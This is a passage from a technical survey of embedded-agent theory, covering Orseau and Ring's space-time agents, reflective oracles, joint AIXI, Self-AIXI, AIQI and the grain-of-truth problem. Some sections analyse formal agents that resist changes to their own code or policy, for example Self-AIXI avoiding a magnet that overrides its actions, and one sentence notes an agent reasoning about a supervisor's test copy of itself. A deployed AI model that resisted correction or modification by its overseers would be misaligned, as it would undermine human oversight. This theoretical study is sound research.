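### A pattern that has to survive

Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, shows what such an agent might look like. Every cell of an infinite grid is live or dead, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The initial program $\pi_1$ is the state of a square of cells, and the cells around the square can be in any state. Utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside the square, which Orseau and Ring call the agent's heart, is intact, and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may enter the square and destroy the heart.

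Suppose the square has 10 by 10 cells, which allows $2^{100}$ initial patterns, and the heart is a block of four live cells that stays the same if nothing touches it. The rules are deterministic, but designers don't know the state of the surrounding cells, so they must assign probabilities. If the chance that a glider destroys an undefended heart is 1 per cent per step, the heart survives for about 100 steps on average. A seven-cell pattern called an eater can absorb a glider and then return to its original shape. If eaters inside the square stop nine out of ten gliders, the average rises to about 1,000 steps.

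The best pattern also depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.9$, the undefended heart is worth 9.2 and the defended one 9.9, only 8 per cent more, although it survives ten times as long. Designers who discount this heavily have little reason to use cells for defence.

The pattern does not have to represent the utility function or the discounting. An eater has no goal and learns nothing, but it may still be part of the optimal $\pi_1$. Orseau and Ring expect that if the square is large enough, the best pattern may have to learn about its surroundings and respond intelligently.

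The agent's boundary may not last. The heart could drift out of its original square, or the pattern could spread until it is no longer clear which cells belong to it. The later contents $\pi_2,\pi_3,\dots$ are therefore better understood as the contents of whatever part of the world the utility function depends on. That part can be the entire grid, for example if utility is the total number of live cells.

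### Choice, identity and self-modification

According to Orseau and Ring, only the process that determines the initial program, such as its programmers, has genuine choice. Everything the agent does afterwards results from the environment's computation on the agent's bits. They add that the programmers are also part of the environment, so the agent ultimately comes from the world's initial conditions. Taken literally, this means the programmers have no more choice than their program. $\pi_1$ is a free choice in the equation because the equation describes the problem from the programmers' point of view.

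The same distribution $\rho$ covers a program that rewrites itself, a technician who replaces it, and a cosmic ray that flips one of its bits, so self-modification is no longer a special kind of action. The theorem that realistic agents make only harmless changes has no direct counterpart here, because that theorem compares the successor a policy selects with others the policy could have selected.

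Designers who use this equation still evaluate the future as a realistic agent does, using a fixed utility function and accounting for what will happen to the program. The program can be of any kind. If a chess program would eventually set its own utility to the constant 1, its bad play afterwards lowers $V(\pi_1)$, no matter how highly the program would rate its own future.

The definition also avoids problems with self-reference. An embedded agent's calculations change the world, so predicting the effects of its actions includes predicting the effects of making the prediction. The definition doesn't require this, because it only compares the outcomes of different initial programs. The best program may or may not reason about itself, depending on whether this helps in its environment.

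Proving what an embedded agent will do is much harder. Hibbard's proof that an agent keeps its policy function requires that the agent and the environment affect each other only through actions and observations. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he finds it hard to imagine a proof that any agent in the real world could avoid being changed in other ways. He recommends spending significant resources on defence and estimating the probability that the agent will depart from its design. Before using new hardware, his proposed program can also check, to within a set probability of error, that the hardware will compute what it should.

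Orseau and Ring leave open what makes something the same agent over time. The initial program, the utility function and the discounting are all candidates. Leuenberger treats identity as a matter of degree. He describes a person as a sequence of mind-states, which are detailed encodings of the brain, and uses a universal prior updated on the present state $a$. The utility of another state $b$ then has a weight of about $2^{-K(b\mid a)}$, where $K(b\mid a)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $b$ from $a$. By this measure, a person should care about an exact copy of himself, wherever it is. The derivation holds only up to constant factors, and several of its steps are rough approximations.

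### Does the model assume too little?

Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but it makes so few assumptions that they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. The eater, for example, satisfies the definition, though most people would not call it intelligent.

Orseau answered similar criticism in an interview by Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. Some people worried that choosing the best bits for a block of memory loses the essence of agency, which is to deal with inputs and outputs. He agreed that the framework is general enough to describe a stone, as a program that ignores its inputs and always outputs the same value. But he argued that a real AI might copy itself or split into parts on many machines, which would make it hard to identify a single agent with one set of inputs and outputs.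 He said people should "blame the real world" if they find the framework too difficult to work with.

This argument defends the equation as a description of the designers' problem. The equation covers cases that modification-independence excludes, such as a partner who inspects the robot's memory before trading. But the argument does not show that the equation explains anything about intelligence. The standard framework also makes every policy optimal for some utility function, but because it separates actions from percepts, it allows further theorems, such as the theorem that AIXI learns the value of its own policy. The space-time equation has no percepts to predict and no later decisions to evaluate, and Orseau and Ring derive no comparable theorem from it. They acknowledge that their framework might be a step backward for specialised AI, because it makes reasoning about an agent's actions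 less explicit.

Orseau doesn't think researchers should always use the embedded model. In Muehlhauser's interview, he considers the traditional framework quite safe as long as the agent's brain can't break, age, or be affected by things like heat and magnetic fields. Otherwise, the agent may compute its actions differently than it expects.

### Realistic world-models

The equation also requires a distribution $\rho$ over how the world develops. Orseau and Ring admit that we have very little insight into this distribution. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, objects that a $\rho$ that already contains our beliefs about the world does little to explain how an agent inside the world should form its own.

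He calls this the problem of naturalized induction, and divides it into three open questions. The first is which environments an algorithm should have to learn. Scoring it on all computable environments would be strange, because almost none of them contain the algorithm, but no one has a satisfactory definition of what it means for an environment to contain an algorithm. The second is how to measure success when the agent can build new sensors or make the world easier to predict. The third is how to give simpler possible worlds more weight.

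Limiting the universal mixture to small, fast programs does not let a predictor represent a world that contains it. Suppose the predictor considers all programs of exactly 10 bits and runs each for up to 1,000 steps per turn. It may need about a million steps per turn, and any world that computes it would need at least as many. Since the predictor considers only worlds that need at most 1,000, Soares concludes that it assigns probability zero to its own existence. The predictor may still predict its observations well using a hypothesis that omits it, but it can't use that hypothesis to reason about what happens to itself.

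Soares's Heating Up game shows why this matters for decisions. A box contains ten prizes. The agent can take one, or crack the box open and take them all, which requires a very large amount of computation. If the box detects too much heat from the agent, it destroys the prizes. The reward therefore depends on both the agent's action and how the agent calculates it, and he points out that Legg's measure of intelligence cannot represent this.

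The space-time equation can represent this problem. A program that cracks the box by brute force overheats the machine and gets 0, and a program that takes one prize gets 1. If the designers know a shortcut that they think has a 20 per cent chance of keeping the machine cool enough, a program that uses it is worth $0.2\cdot10=2$. An agent facing the box would have to estimate this chance itself, and Soares asks how it could do so when it can't fully simulate the world that contains it.

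He also raises a difficulty about what an action "would" lead to. If a deterministic program in a deterministic world takes one prize, it is unclear what it means to ask what would have happened if it had taken ten. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem for the agent by comparing initial programs instead of actions. The problem remains for the programmers, who belong to the same world and will install only one program.

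Goals are also harder to define when there is no reward signal. In Soares's example, the aim is to create as much diamond as possible, where diamond is defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The utility function must identify atoms in any model of the world, including one based on physics its designers did not anticipate. This extends the difficulty Hibbard's agent has in finding John Smith in its learned model.

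### Decision processes with embedded agents

In the master's thesis *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, Miles (2021) gives up some of this generality to run experiments. In this model, an agent consists of a brain, a set of sensors and a set of actions. At each step, the brain receives the reward and the sensor readings and returns an action and a new brain. A transition function then takes the state of the world, all the agents and their actions, and returns a new state and a new list of agents. The environment can therefore add, damage or remove any agent. Because the function updates the agents as well as the world, the whole system develops without outside input.

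Miles tests an algorithm called just-copy-it, which uses Q-learning for ordinary actions. When the algorithm finds an action that would modify it, it creates a copy of itself, lets the copy take the action, and tracks the copy's reward for a fixed time. It then deletes the copy, and makes the modification itself only if the copy did better.

In a grid where drinking whisky permanently makes 90 per cent of an agent's choices exploratory, this algorithm usually avoided the whisky, while ordinary Q-learning drank it. When Miles added coffee, which reverses the effect, Q-learning learned to drink the coffee and then avoid the whisky. Miles then added soap, which erases everything the agent has learned. Q-learning failed because it could not remember to avoid the soap, but Just-copy-it learned to avoid it because the soap erased only its copy's memory.

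The method could accept a harmful modification or reject a useful one. In one run, the copy happened to earn more after drinking the whisky, so the original drank it too. The algorithm also kept rejecting a camera that would have let it see farther, because the copy couldn't learn to use the extra information within the test period. No fixed test period can detect all delayed harm. Miles gives the example of a bomb that goes off after a million steps.

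The algorithm's task is considerably easier because its sensors show which actions would modify it, and it can make a copy whose damage doesn't affect the original. The agents are also only partly embedded. Their brains and sensors are indivisible units, so a half-broken camera has to count as an entirely new sensor, and their reward comes from outside the world through a channel that nothing can corrupt. The experiments therefore support testing modifications on a copy where this is possible, but they provide little evidence about agents that can't isolate the test.

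### Automata of limited capacity

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts from Orseau and Ring's account of fully embedded agents and adds the assumption that the environment is local. The environment must be able to run any algorithm, but every part of it changes by the same rule and depends only on a finite neighbourhood, as in the Game of Life.

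An embedded agent is then an automaton occupying a finite region. It has an internal state $\theta$, receives an input $x$ and follows two rules:

$$y=\pi(x;\theta),\qquad \theta'=u(x;\theta),$$

where $y$ is its output and $u$ is now the rule that updates its state, not a utility function. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the automaton's input includes everything around it that can affect its internal state over a given number of steps, it is equivalent to an ordinary agent that acts in a partially observable environment.

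Locality partly answers Wyeth and Hutter's objection, because it restores the inputs and outputs that Orseau and Ring removed. It also blurs the difference between seeing something and being damaged by it. A glider can reach the heart only by crossing the region's boundary, so formally the glider is an input and the destruction of the heart is an update of the internal state.

Any such automaton has limited capacity, because its internal state occupies finitely many cells. With ten cells that can each be live or dead, it has 1,024 possible states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and repeat itself from then on. It therefore can't produce some patterns of behaviour, whatever its design. Unlike AIXI, such an agent is always smaller than its environment.

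Lewandowski and colleagues want a goal for which such an agent always benefits from further learning. They propose interactivity, the difference

$$K(\text{future behaviour})-K(\text{future behaviour}\mid\text{past behaviour}),$$

where behaviour includes both inputs and outputs. An agent that always outputs 0 in an unchanging world scores about zero, because its future is simple. One that outputs random bits also scores about zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the past. They prove upper and lower bounds on the highest possible score that depend on the agent's capacity.

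This definition is an imperfect measure of adaptation, as an automaton that never adapts can score highly. For example, one that stores 1,000 random bits and repeats them forever scores about 1,000, because the sequence is complex but completely predictable once it has appeared. Lewandowski and colleagues call the link between interactivity and the capacity to adapt speculative.

The version used in practice compares a learner's prediction errors with those of a frozen copy. An agent that stops learning makes the same predictions as its frozen copy, so it scores exactly zero. This rules out the repeating automaton, but only because the score is defined as the benefit of continued learning. The theorem that an agent is suboptimal if it stops learning largely follows from this choice of goal, and does not show that embedded agents with other goals must keep learning.

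In the experiment, an agent observes only its own actions and tries to keep them learnable but not yet learned. Deep linear networks kept doing this and improved with size, especially with more layers. Deep networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear component, ended up producing actions with no predictable structure. The experiment tests continual learning, but it has no environment that could alter the networks, so it provides no evidence about how an agent would cope with changes to its own code.

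## Agents that predict their own actions

An embedded agent's actions are events in its world, so the agent could predict them in the same way as its percepts. AIXI's hypotheses instead take actions as inputs and assign probabilities only to percepts. This separation is the target of the dualism objection. Since 2015, researchers have proposed several agents that also predict their own actions. Such an agent cannot necessarily predict what it would do after a change to its code, and the proposals differ in how far they cover such changes.

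### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

A hypothesis about a world that contains AIXI would have to compute AIXI's actions, and no program can do this. A diagonal argument shows that even the universal mixture's predictions for a sequence of bits are uncomputable. If a program could calculate them, a second program could run it and always print the bit with the lower predicted probability. The resulting sequence would be computable, and the mixture learns to predict every computable sequence. But the mixture would give each bit of this sequence a probability of at most about 1/2, which is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist. AIXI's actions are even harder to compute, because AIXI also has to compare values based on these predictions.

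Making the hypotheses more powerful doesn't close the gap. We could let programs consult an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can settle, such as whether any given program halts. But Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the gap remains for any deterministic oracle, because no program with that oracle can compute the best predictor for such programs.

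### Actions as evidence

Joint AIXI, the variant that Wyeth and Hutter analyse, keeps the computable hypotheses but has them predict actions as well as percepts. It uses one universal distribution $\xi_U$ over the whole sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$ and predicts the next percept by

$$\xi_U(e\mid ha)=\frac{\xi_U(hae)}{\xi_U(ha)}=\sum_i\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)}\;\nu_i(e\mid ha).$$

The agent then follows an optimal policy for these predictions. It differs from AIXI in the fraction on the right, the current weight of hypothesis $\nu_i$, which now depends on how well $\nu_i$ predicted the actions, including the one the agent is still considering.

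For example, an agent might have two equally likely hypotheses, with action $a$ and a good percept independent under both. The action and the percept each have probability 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second. Considering $a$ raises the weight of the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, so the probability of a good percept becomes $0.9\cdot0.9+0.1\cdot0.1=0.82$.

| How the belief treats actions | Good percept after $a$ | Good percept after $b$ |
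|---|---|---|
| As evidence | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| As free inputs | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a good percept is worth 1 and taking $a$ subtracts 0.3, the joint agent values taking $a$ at 0.52 and not taking it at 0.18, so it takes $a$. The action doesn't influence the percept under either hypothesis, so the agent gives up 0.3 and gains only evidence that the percept will be good. Wyeth and Hutter describe joint AIXI as following a kind of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, whereas causal decision theory considers only what an action causes. They add that joint AIXI is somewhat short-sighted even as an evidential agent, because it predicts the next percept without considering the actions it intends to take later.

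The inference is unsound because neither hypothesis describes how the agent chooses its actions, which is by maximising value. The error can outweigh any amount of experience. Suppose these are the only two hypotheses, the agent always takes $a$, and 10 of its first 100 percepts are good. Every $a$ and every good percept multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 9, and every bad percept divides them by 9. The odds become $9^{100+10-90}=9^{20}$ to 1, so the agent expects 90 per cent of percepts to be good, although only 10 per cent have been.

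We can correct this by adding the two missing combinations (frequent $a$ with rare good percepts, and the reverse) to the class and giving all four equal weight. The prediction is then 0.5 after either action. More generally, Wyeth and Hutter show that if the hypotheses are pairs of a policy and an environment, and the prior treats the two as independent, the actions cancel out and the percept predictions match AIXI's up to a constant factor in the weights. The universal distribution $\xi_U$ includes all such pairs, but it also includes programs that produce actions and percepts by a common mechanism, and some of these are shorter than any description of the two parts separately.

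They also consider a compromise, which first turns every joint hypothesis into an environment and then updates only on percepts. Under a hypothesis, actions can still be evidence about percepts, but the hypothesis gains no weight for predicting the actions well. The resulting mixture dominates the mixtures used by AIXI and joint AIXI, meaning that its probability for any sequence of percepts is at least a fixed fraction of theirs.

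Although joint AIXI predicts its own actions, it doesn't use these predictions to plan. Like AIXI, it assumes that it will take the best action at every later step, so it is an ignorant agent in the sense used earlier. The robot from the earlier example always pushes right, for a reward of 0, while a magnet is on its casing. Joint AIXI would learn to predict the push to the right with near certainty, but it would still value a future with the magnet as if it were going to push left.

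### An environment that copies the action

Researchers had long assumed, usually without proof, that joint AIXI would fail. Wyeth and Hutter proved that it fails in about the simplest possible environment, where the reward is a copy of the agent's one-bit action. For some infinite sequence of actions, the joint probability that joint AIXI assigns to all the rewards so far tends to zero. AIXI's own mixture cannot fail in this way, because the joint probability it assigns to the correct rewards never falls below a fixed bound, which is about one in a thousand if the copying rule takes 10 bits to describe.

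The proof relies on a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about predicting selected bits. They found a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, but the universal distribution never converges on predicting this repetition because the odd bits are so irregular.

The failure disappears if we rescale the probabilities of the possible next symbols so that they sum to 1. With this normalisation, joint AIXI's belief learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. Since the rescaled predictions converge to the truth, the original belief must eventually give almost no probability to the wrong reward. Its recurring error is therefore the missing probability, the amount by which its predictions sum to less than 1. For example, if it gives the correct reward a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.001, the missing probability is 0.399, and rescaling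 raises the correct reward's probability to 0.998. If we read missing probability as death, joint AIXI has learned the rule but repeatedly expects to die before the next reward arrives. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that normalisation also works for environments with random percepts, though this is an open problem.

The negative theorem needs an adversary to choose the actions. No computable sequence of actions can cause the failure, because the whole history would then be computable and the universal distribution would learn it. For example, the sensible policy in the copying environment is to choose 1 forever, which produces only 1s. Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case because AIXI-like agents choose actions that their own hypotheses can't generate, which makes it hard to find useful guarantees about those actions. They don't know whether joint AIXI, choosing its own actions, would behave well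 in reasonable environments.

### Oracles that may answer at random

In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way around the diagonal argument. Their oracle answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Given a program $T$, a history $x$ and a threshold $p$, the oracle answers whether $T$ outputs 1 after $x$ with probability greater than $p$. If the true probability is $q$, the oracle must answer yes when $p<q$ and no when $p>q$. When $p=q$, it may answer at random.

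Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the oracle says:

- If the oracle always says yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is false.
- If the oracle always says no, the program always outputs 1, and the answer is false again.
- If the oracle says yes with probability 0.6, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle should have said no every time.
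- If the oracle says yes with probability 0.5, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5. This equals the threshold, so the oracle was allowed to answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer this query by flipping a fair coin. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that consistent answers exist for all programs at once.

The oracle also handles programs that never finish. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may treat $q$ as any number from 0.5 to 0.8, as long as its answers are consistent. Every program's output probabilities therefore sum to 1, with no missing probability to interpret. Another program can find $q$ by repeatedly halving the range, and ten queries determine it to within a thousandth.

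Consistent answers need not be unique. A program that queries the oracle with the same question as before and then outputs the oracle's answer could always output 1 or always output 0, and the prediction would be correct either way. Different reflective oracles can settle such cases differently. The prediction helps determine what the program does rather than revealing an existing fact about it.

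### An agent inside its own class

In 2015, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used these oracles to define reflective AIXI, an agent whose hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed proofs that the agent is itself a program with access to a reflective oracle.

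1. **The belief.** A program with the oracle can produce a mixture that gives every hypothesis in the class a positive weight. If the weights sum to less than 1, the program needs its own completed predictions as part of the calculation. It gets them by asking the oracle about itself, without ever running itself.
2. **The values.** With a suitable discount factor, the program can estimate the value of each action to any precision, because rewards in the distant future hardly matter.
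3. **The choice.** Estimates alone can't settle a tie, because no finite precision shows that two values are exactly equal. The agent therefore constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12[\,Q(ha)-Q(hb)+1\,]$, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and asks the oracle whether this exceeds 1/2.

If $a$ has value 0.7 and $b$ has value 0.6, the constructed program outputs 1 with probability 0.55, so the oracle returns yes and the agent takes $a$. If the two values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but either action is then optimal.

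A world that contains such an agent can therefore be one of the agent's own hypotheses, and the theorem that the agent learns the value of its own policy applies in that world. *Reflective Oracles* had already suggested this use for a predictor that is part of the environment it predicts.

The agent is also easier to approximate than AIXI. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, whereas AIXI's exact policy is not. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that reflective AIXI has an anytime algorithm, which can act at any moment on its current guesses at the oracle's answers and improves with more computation. But the result gives no bound on how long the guesses take to settle, so it shows what is possible in principle without providing a practical method.

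Closure under such constructions also solves the copying problem. Kusum compares the reflective predictor with a hypothesis that follows the copying rule on even bits and uses the predictor's own probabilities on odd bits. This hypothesis belongs to the class because a program can get those probabilities from the oracle. The construction isn't available in the ordinary universal class because the conditional probabilities of $\xi_U$ are too hard to compute. The two predictors agree on every odd bit, so any difference in their performance comes from the even bits. If the comparison hypothesis takes 20 bits to describe, the reflective predictor's total logarithmic error on the even bits is at most 20, so it can give the correct bit a probability below 1/2 at most 20 times, whoever chooses the odd bits.

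A joint agent with this predictor would therefore learn the copying environment whatever actions it took. Kusum extends the result to rules that specify only probabilities, a case that normalisation may not cover.

Reflective AIXI can thus reason about exact copies of itself, including a copy that a supervisor runs as a test. It still plans as AIXI does, assuming that the optimal policy will choose all its later actions. It can use the oracle to predict what a given program will do, but its definition does not cover the case where a different program takes over choosing its actions.

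### The grain-of-truth problem

Economists met the same circularity in game theory. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The theorem requires each player's beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", a positive probability for the strategies the other players actually use. Those strategies are best responses to the other players' own beliefs, so the problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

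Small examples are easy to find. One class for the repeated prisoner's dilemma contains the strategies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until anyone defects, and defect from then on. A player who expects the opponent to stop cooperating at step 50 does best to stop at step 49, and that strategy is also in the class. This example works only for one known game, and several theorems suggested that much richer classes were impossible.

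In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to construct a much richer class of strategies. It contains every computable strategy, together with the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the class. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the earlier paper did not state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem fully correctly, and they supply one. They also show that in games whose rules the players don't know, if every player uses Thompson sampling, the probability that a given player is within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of its best response tends to 1. The strategies can be limit computable.

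Matching pennies shows what the oracle contributes. Two players each choose a side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who can predict the opponent wins every time, so two players who both learn to predict each other have to randomise. Yet a player who maximises expected reward has a reason to randomise only if both sides have exactly the same expected reward. Dean Foster and Peyton Young used this to prove an impossibility result by adding a small random real number to each reward, so that exact ties almost never occur. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so such changes to the rewards fall outside it, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two expected rewards exactly equal.

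This depends on all players using the same oracle. Different oracles resolve self-fulfilling predictions differently, so two players with different oracles could each hold consistent beliefs and still be wrong about each other. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify for separate agents, but more sensible for a single agent that uses one oracle for beliefs about both itself and its environment.

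### Self-AIXI

A different reason for self-prediction is to avoid planning. DeepMind's AlphaZero and MuZero search through possible futures, then train a network to predict the actions that the search recommends, which makes later searches cheaper. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, take this idea to its limit. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which it updates on its own actions. It chooses

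$$\pi_S(h)\in\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(ha),$$

where $Q^\zeta_\xi(ha)$ is the value of taking $a$ now and afterwards acting as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI optimises over all future actions, whereas Self-AIXI optimises only the next one.

The best action is worth at least as much as the average of the actions that $\zeta$ predicts, so each choice matches or improves on the predicted behaviour. The agent then adds this choice to its history, $\zeta$ learns to expect such choices, and the next improvement starts from a better policy. Catt and colleagues compared approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in two.

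Their proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI in expected value has gaps. It assumes that the class of policies behind $\zeta$ contains Self-AIXI itself. Adding Self-AIXI to the class doesn't solve this, because it changes $\zeta$, which changes what Self-AIXI does. Wyeth and colleagues fill this gap with reflective oracles. They also correct an equation that averages over policies without updating on the action under consideration. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be following a careful policy, which takes $a$ with probability 0.9 and earns a reward of 10 later, or a careless one, which takes $a$ with probability 0.1 and earns nothing. Without the update, $a$ and $b$ both look worth 5. With it, $a$ is worth 9 and $b$ is worth 1, because taking $a$ is evidence that the agent is careful. Actions are evidence here too, but only about the agent, because its beliefs about the environment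 and about itself remain independent.

Another assumption limits how badly the agent may do after actions that it doesn't take. For example, suppose an agent plays repeated rounds of two steps. On the first step, it stays or goes. If it stays, it gets a reward of 0.6 on the second step. If it goes, it then chooses left for a reward of 1 or right for 0. If $\zeta$ assigns left and right equal probability, going seems to be worth 0.5, so Self-AIXI stays. It would choose left if it went, but it never goes, so it never gets the data that would correct $\zeta$. AIXI goes immediately because it assumes that it will choose well later.

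Catt and colleagues call this assumption being sensible off-policy. It requires that the agent's average shortfall from the best possible value after the worst action be less than $1/\gamma$ times its shortfall after the actions it takes. For $\gamma=0.9$ the limit is 1.11. In the example, the ratio is about 1.3 if we measure the shortfall by the policy that $\zeta$ predicts, as the proof does. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the assumption holds except for some exotic classes of environments. The example is not exotic, which suggests that an unlucky prior over policies is enough to violate the assumption.

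Self-AIXI comes closer than the other agents to foreseeing a change in its own policy. If the robot with the magnet records the actions it actually carried out, $\zeta$ can learn that the robot pushes right whenever the magnet is there. With $\gamma=0.9$, Self-AIXI then values a permanent magnet at about 0 and its absence at 10, so it avoids the magnet. $\zeta$ models the override like any other regularity in the agent's behaviour. The same would hold for a virus that has often infected the program, or for whisky that makes later actions random.

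This foresight depends on past examples. The first time a Mars rover hits a rock and damages its computer, $\zeta$ has no data on how a damaged computer behaves and can only extrapolate from its prior. The convergence theorem also doesn't cover overrides, since it assumes that the agent's own maximisation produces every action. Because the two mixtures are independent, Self-AIXI can't represent a trading partner who reads its code before deciding what to offer.

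### Exploration in place of an assumption

Kim and Lee avoid the off-policy assumption by having Self-AIXI take a random action with probability $\tau$ at each step. If $\tau=0.1$ and there are two actions, the agent in the example goes at least 5 per cent of the time and then chooses left 95 per cent of the time. Once the self-model has learned this, the agent values going at 0.95 and starts to go whenever it isn't exploring. It then earns $0.95\cdot0.95+0.05\cdot0.6=0.93$ per round, compared with 1 for an agent that never explores and already knows what to do.

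The proof applies the same idea to every detour that the agent might consider:

1. The agent's predictions converge to the truth along the path that it follows.
2. Exploration gives every action a probability of at least $\tau$ divided by the number of actions, or 1/20 here. A detour of three actions therefore has at least $1/8000$ of the probability that it would have if the agent chose it deliberately. Errors on the detour can be at most about 8,000 times as large as on the path, and they still shrink to zero.
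3. The agent's shortfall from the optimum is at most the sum of its one-step losses along a detour of $L$ steps, plus $\gamma^L$ for everything later. Since the agent nearly maximises its value at each step, these losses become small.

The agent eventually comes within a chosen $\varepsilon$ of the optimum if $\tau$ is small enough, but this may take a very long time. With $\gamma=0.9$, reducing the last term to 0.01 takes 44 steps, over which the factor in the second step of the proof grows to about $10^{57}$.

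Random exploration is also a poor way to learn about self-modification. At this exploration rate, an agent that can damage its program with a single action has less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding that action for 100 steps. If the damage is permanent, the action is a trap, and the guarantee of near-optimality means little.

Kim and Lee's main agent, AIQI, also needs no separate model of its policy, because it directly predicts the return, the discounted reward that follows an action. If AIQI looks 44 steps ahead, it doesn't yet know the returns of its last 43 actions. It therefore inserts known returns into its history only at regular intervals of at least 44 steps, and uses a separate predictor for each possible starting point.

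Self-reference arises again in a different form, because the return depends on what AIQI does next. Its predictors need a grain of truth about returns under AIQI's policy, which depends on those predictors. Kim and Lee again use a reflective oracle to meet this condition.

In principle, AIQI can learn that an action harms its later behaviour without representing that behaviour. If returns have usually been low after whisky, it predicts low returns after whisky. But those returns depend on the policy that produced the history. Suppose another program had controlled the agent in the earlier example and always turned right after going. AIQI would inherit a record in which the return from going is 0, so it would prefer to stay, even though it would itself turn left after going. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way even when some policy could learn to act optimally from the same record,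 a case in which AIXI succeeds. An agent whose program has just changed is in a similar position, because the old program produced its record of returns.

### Universes instead of environments

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines self-prediction with joint AIXI's connection between actions and percepts. Its agents hold beliefs about which universe they are in. Each possible universe describes how the agent and everything around it develop together, including how they learn. The most general version uses reflective oracles and a prior that favours simple universes, so the agent's true universe can be among its hypotheses.

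Beliefs of this kind link an agent's actions to those of similar agents. If two agents run the same 1,000-bit program, a description of their universe has to include the program only once. If they run unrelated programs of that length, the description is about 1,000 bits longer, which makes the universe about $2^{1000}$ times less likely under a simplicity prior. The paper proves that such a prior always creates some dependence between the agent's policy and its environment. An agent with this prior therefore takes its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose.

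The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Suppose each player receives a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 5 and the other player 0. If the agent believes its copy will make the same choice with probability $q$, cooperating has expected reward $3q$ and defecting has expected reward $q+5(1-q)=5-4q$. Cooperation is better when $q$ is above 5/7, or about 0.71. A causal reasoner holds the copy's choice fixed and defects, since defecting gives a higher reward whatever the copy does.

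This is the same inference that led the joint agent to give up 0.3 for nothing. It is better justified here because the copies' choices do come from the same program, and because the hypotheses can include the process that generates the agent's actions. A problem remains with actions that the agent rarely takes. Suppose it gives weight 0.999 to a universe in which it defects with probability 0.001, and weight 0.001 to one in which it defects half the time. When it considers defecting, the weight of the second universe rises to about a third. Its estimate of the value of defecting then depends heavily on a hypothesis that experience had almost ruled out.

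The paper proves that if the grain-of-truth condition holds, the agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. These beliefs can be wrong about choices that no agent makes. The paper also defines a stricter equilibrium based on the true similarities, but the convergence result does not cover it.

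A universe can also contain a technician who edits the agent's program, or an anvil that destroys it, since the hypothesis describes how both the agent and the world develop. An agent in this framework can predict such an event in a way that AIXI can't. Whether it acts on the prediction depends on how it plans, and the paper allows for both full planning and learning a policy from the agent's own predictions. A planner that chooses the best action at every later step plans as if it could still choose the edited program's actions, as joint AIXI does with the magnet. An agent that relies on predictions of its own actions, like Self-AIXI, takes the edit into account.

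### Self-improvement

Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, but consider its use of unlimited computation a serious drawback. They leave open how reflective AIXI would treat recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an agent builds a better one.

A program with a reflective oracle can estimate the value of handing control to a proposed successor, even if that successor uses the same oracle to evaluate its own successors. The program doesn't need to prove that the successor's reasoning is sound, so the Löbian obstacle that affects the Gödel machine's proof searcher doesn't arise in the same form. We could therefore combine reflective oracles with the realistic value function and let the agent choose its next policy. But an optimal agent would find no successor better than itself, because the oracle answers immediately,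 so faster code wouldn't help.

Real approximations of the agent would have limited computing time, so a faster successor could be an improvement. Their guesses at the oracle's answers could also still change, so a successor that had settled on different answers might make different choices. The existing theorems describe the agent only in the limit, where neither of these things happens.
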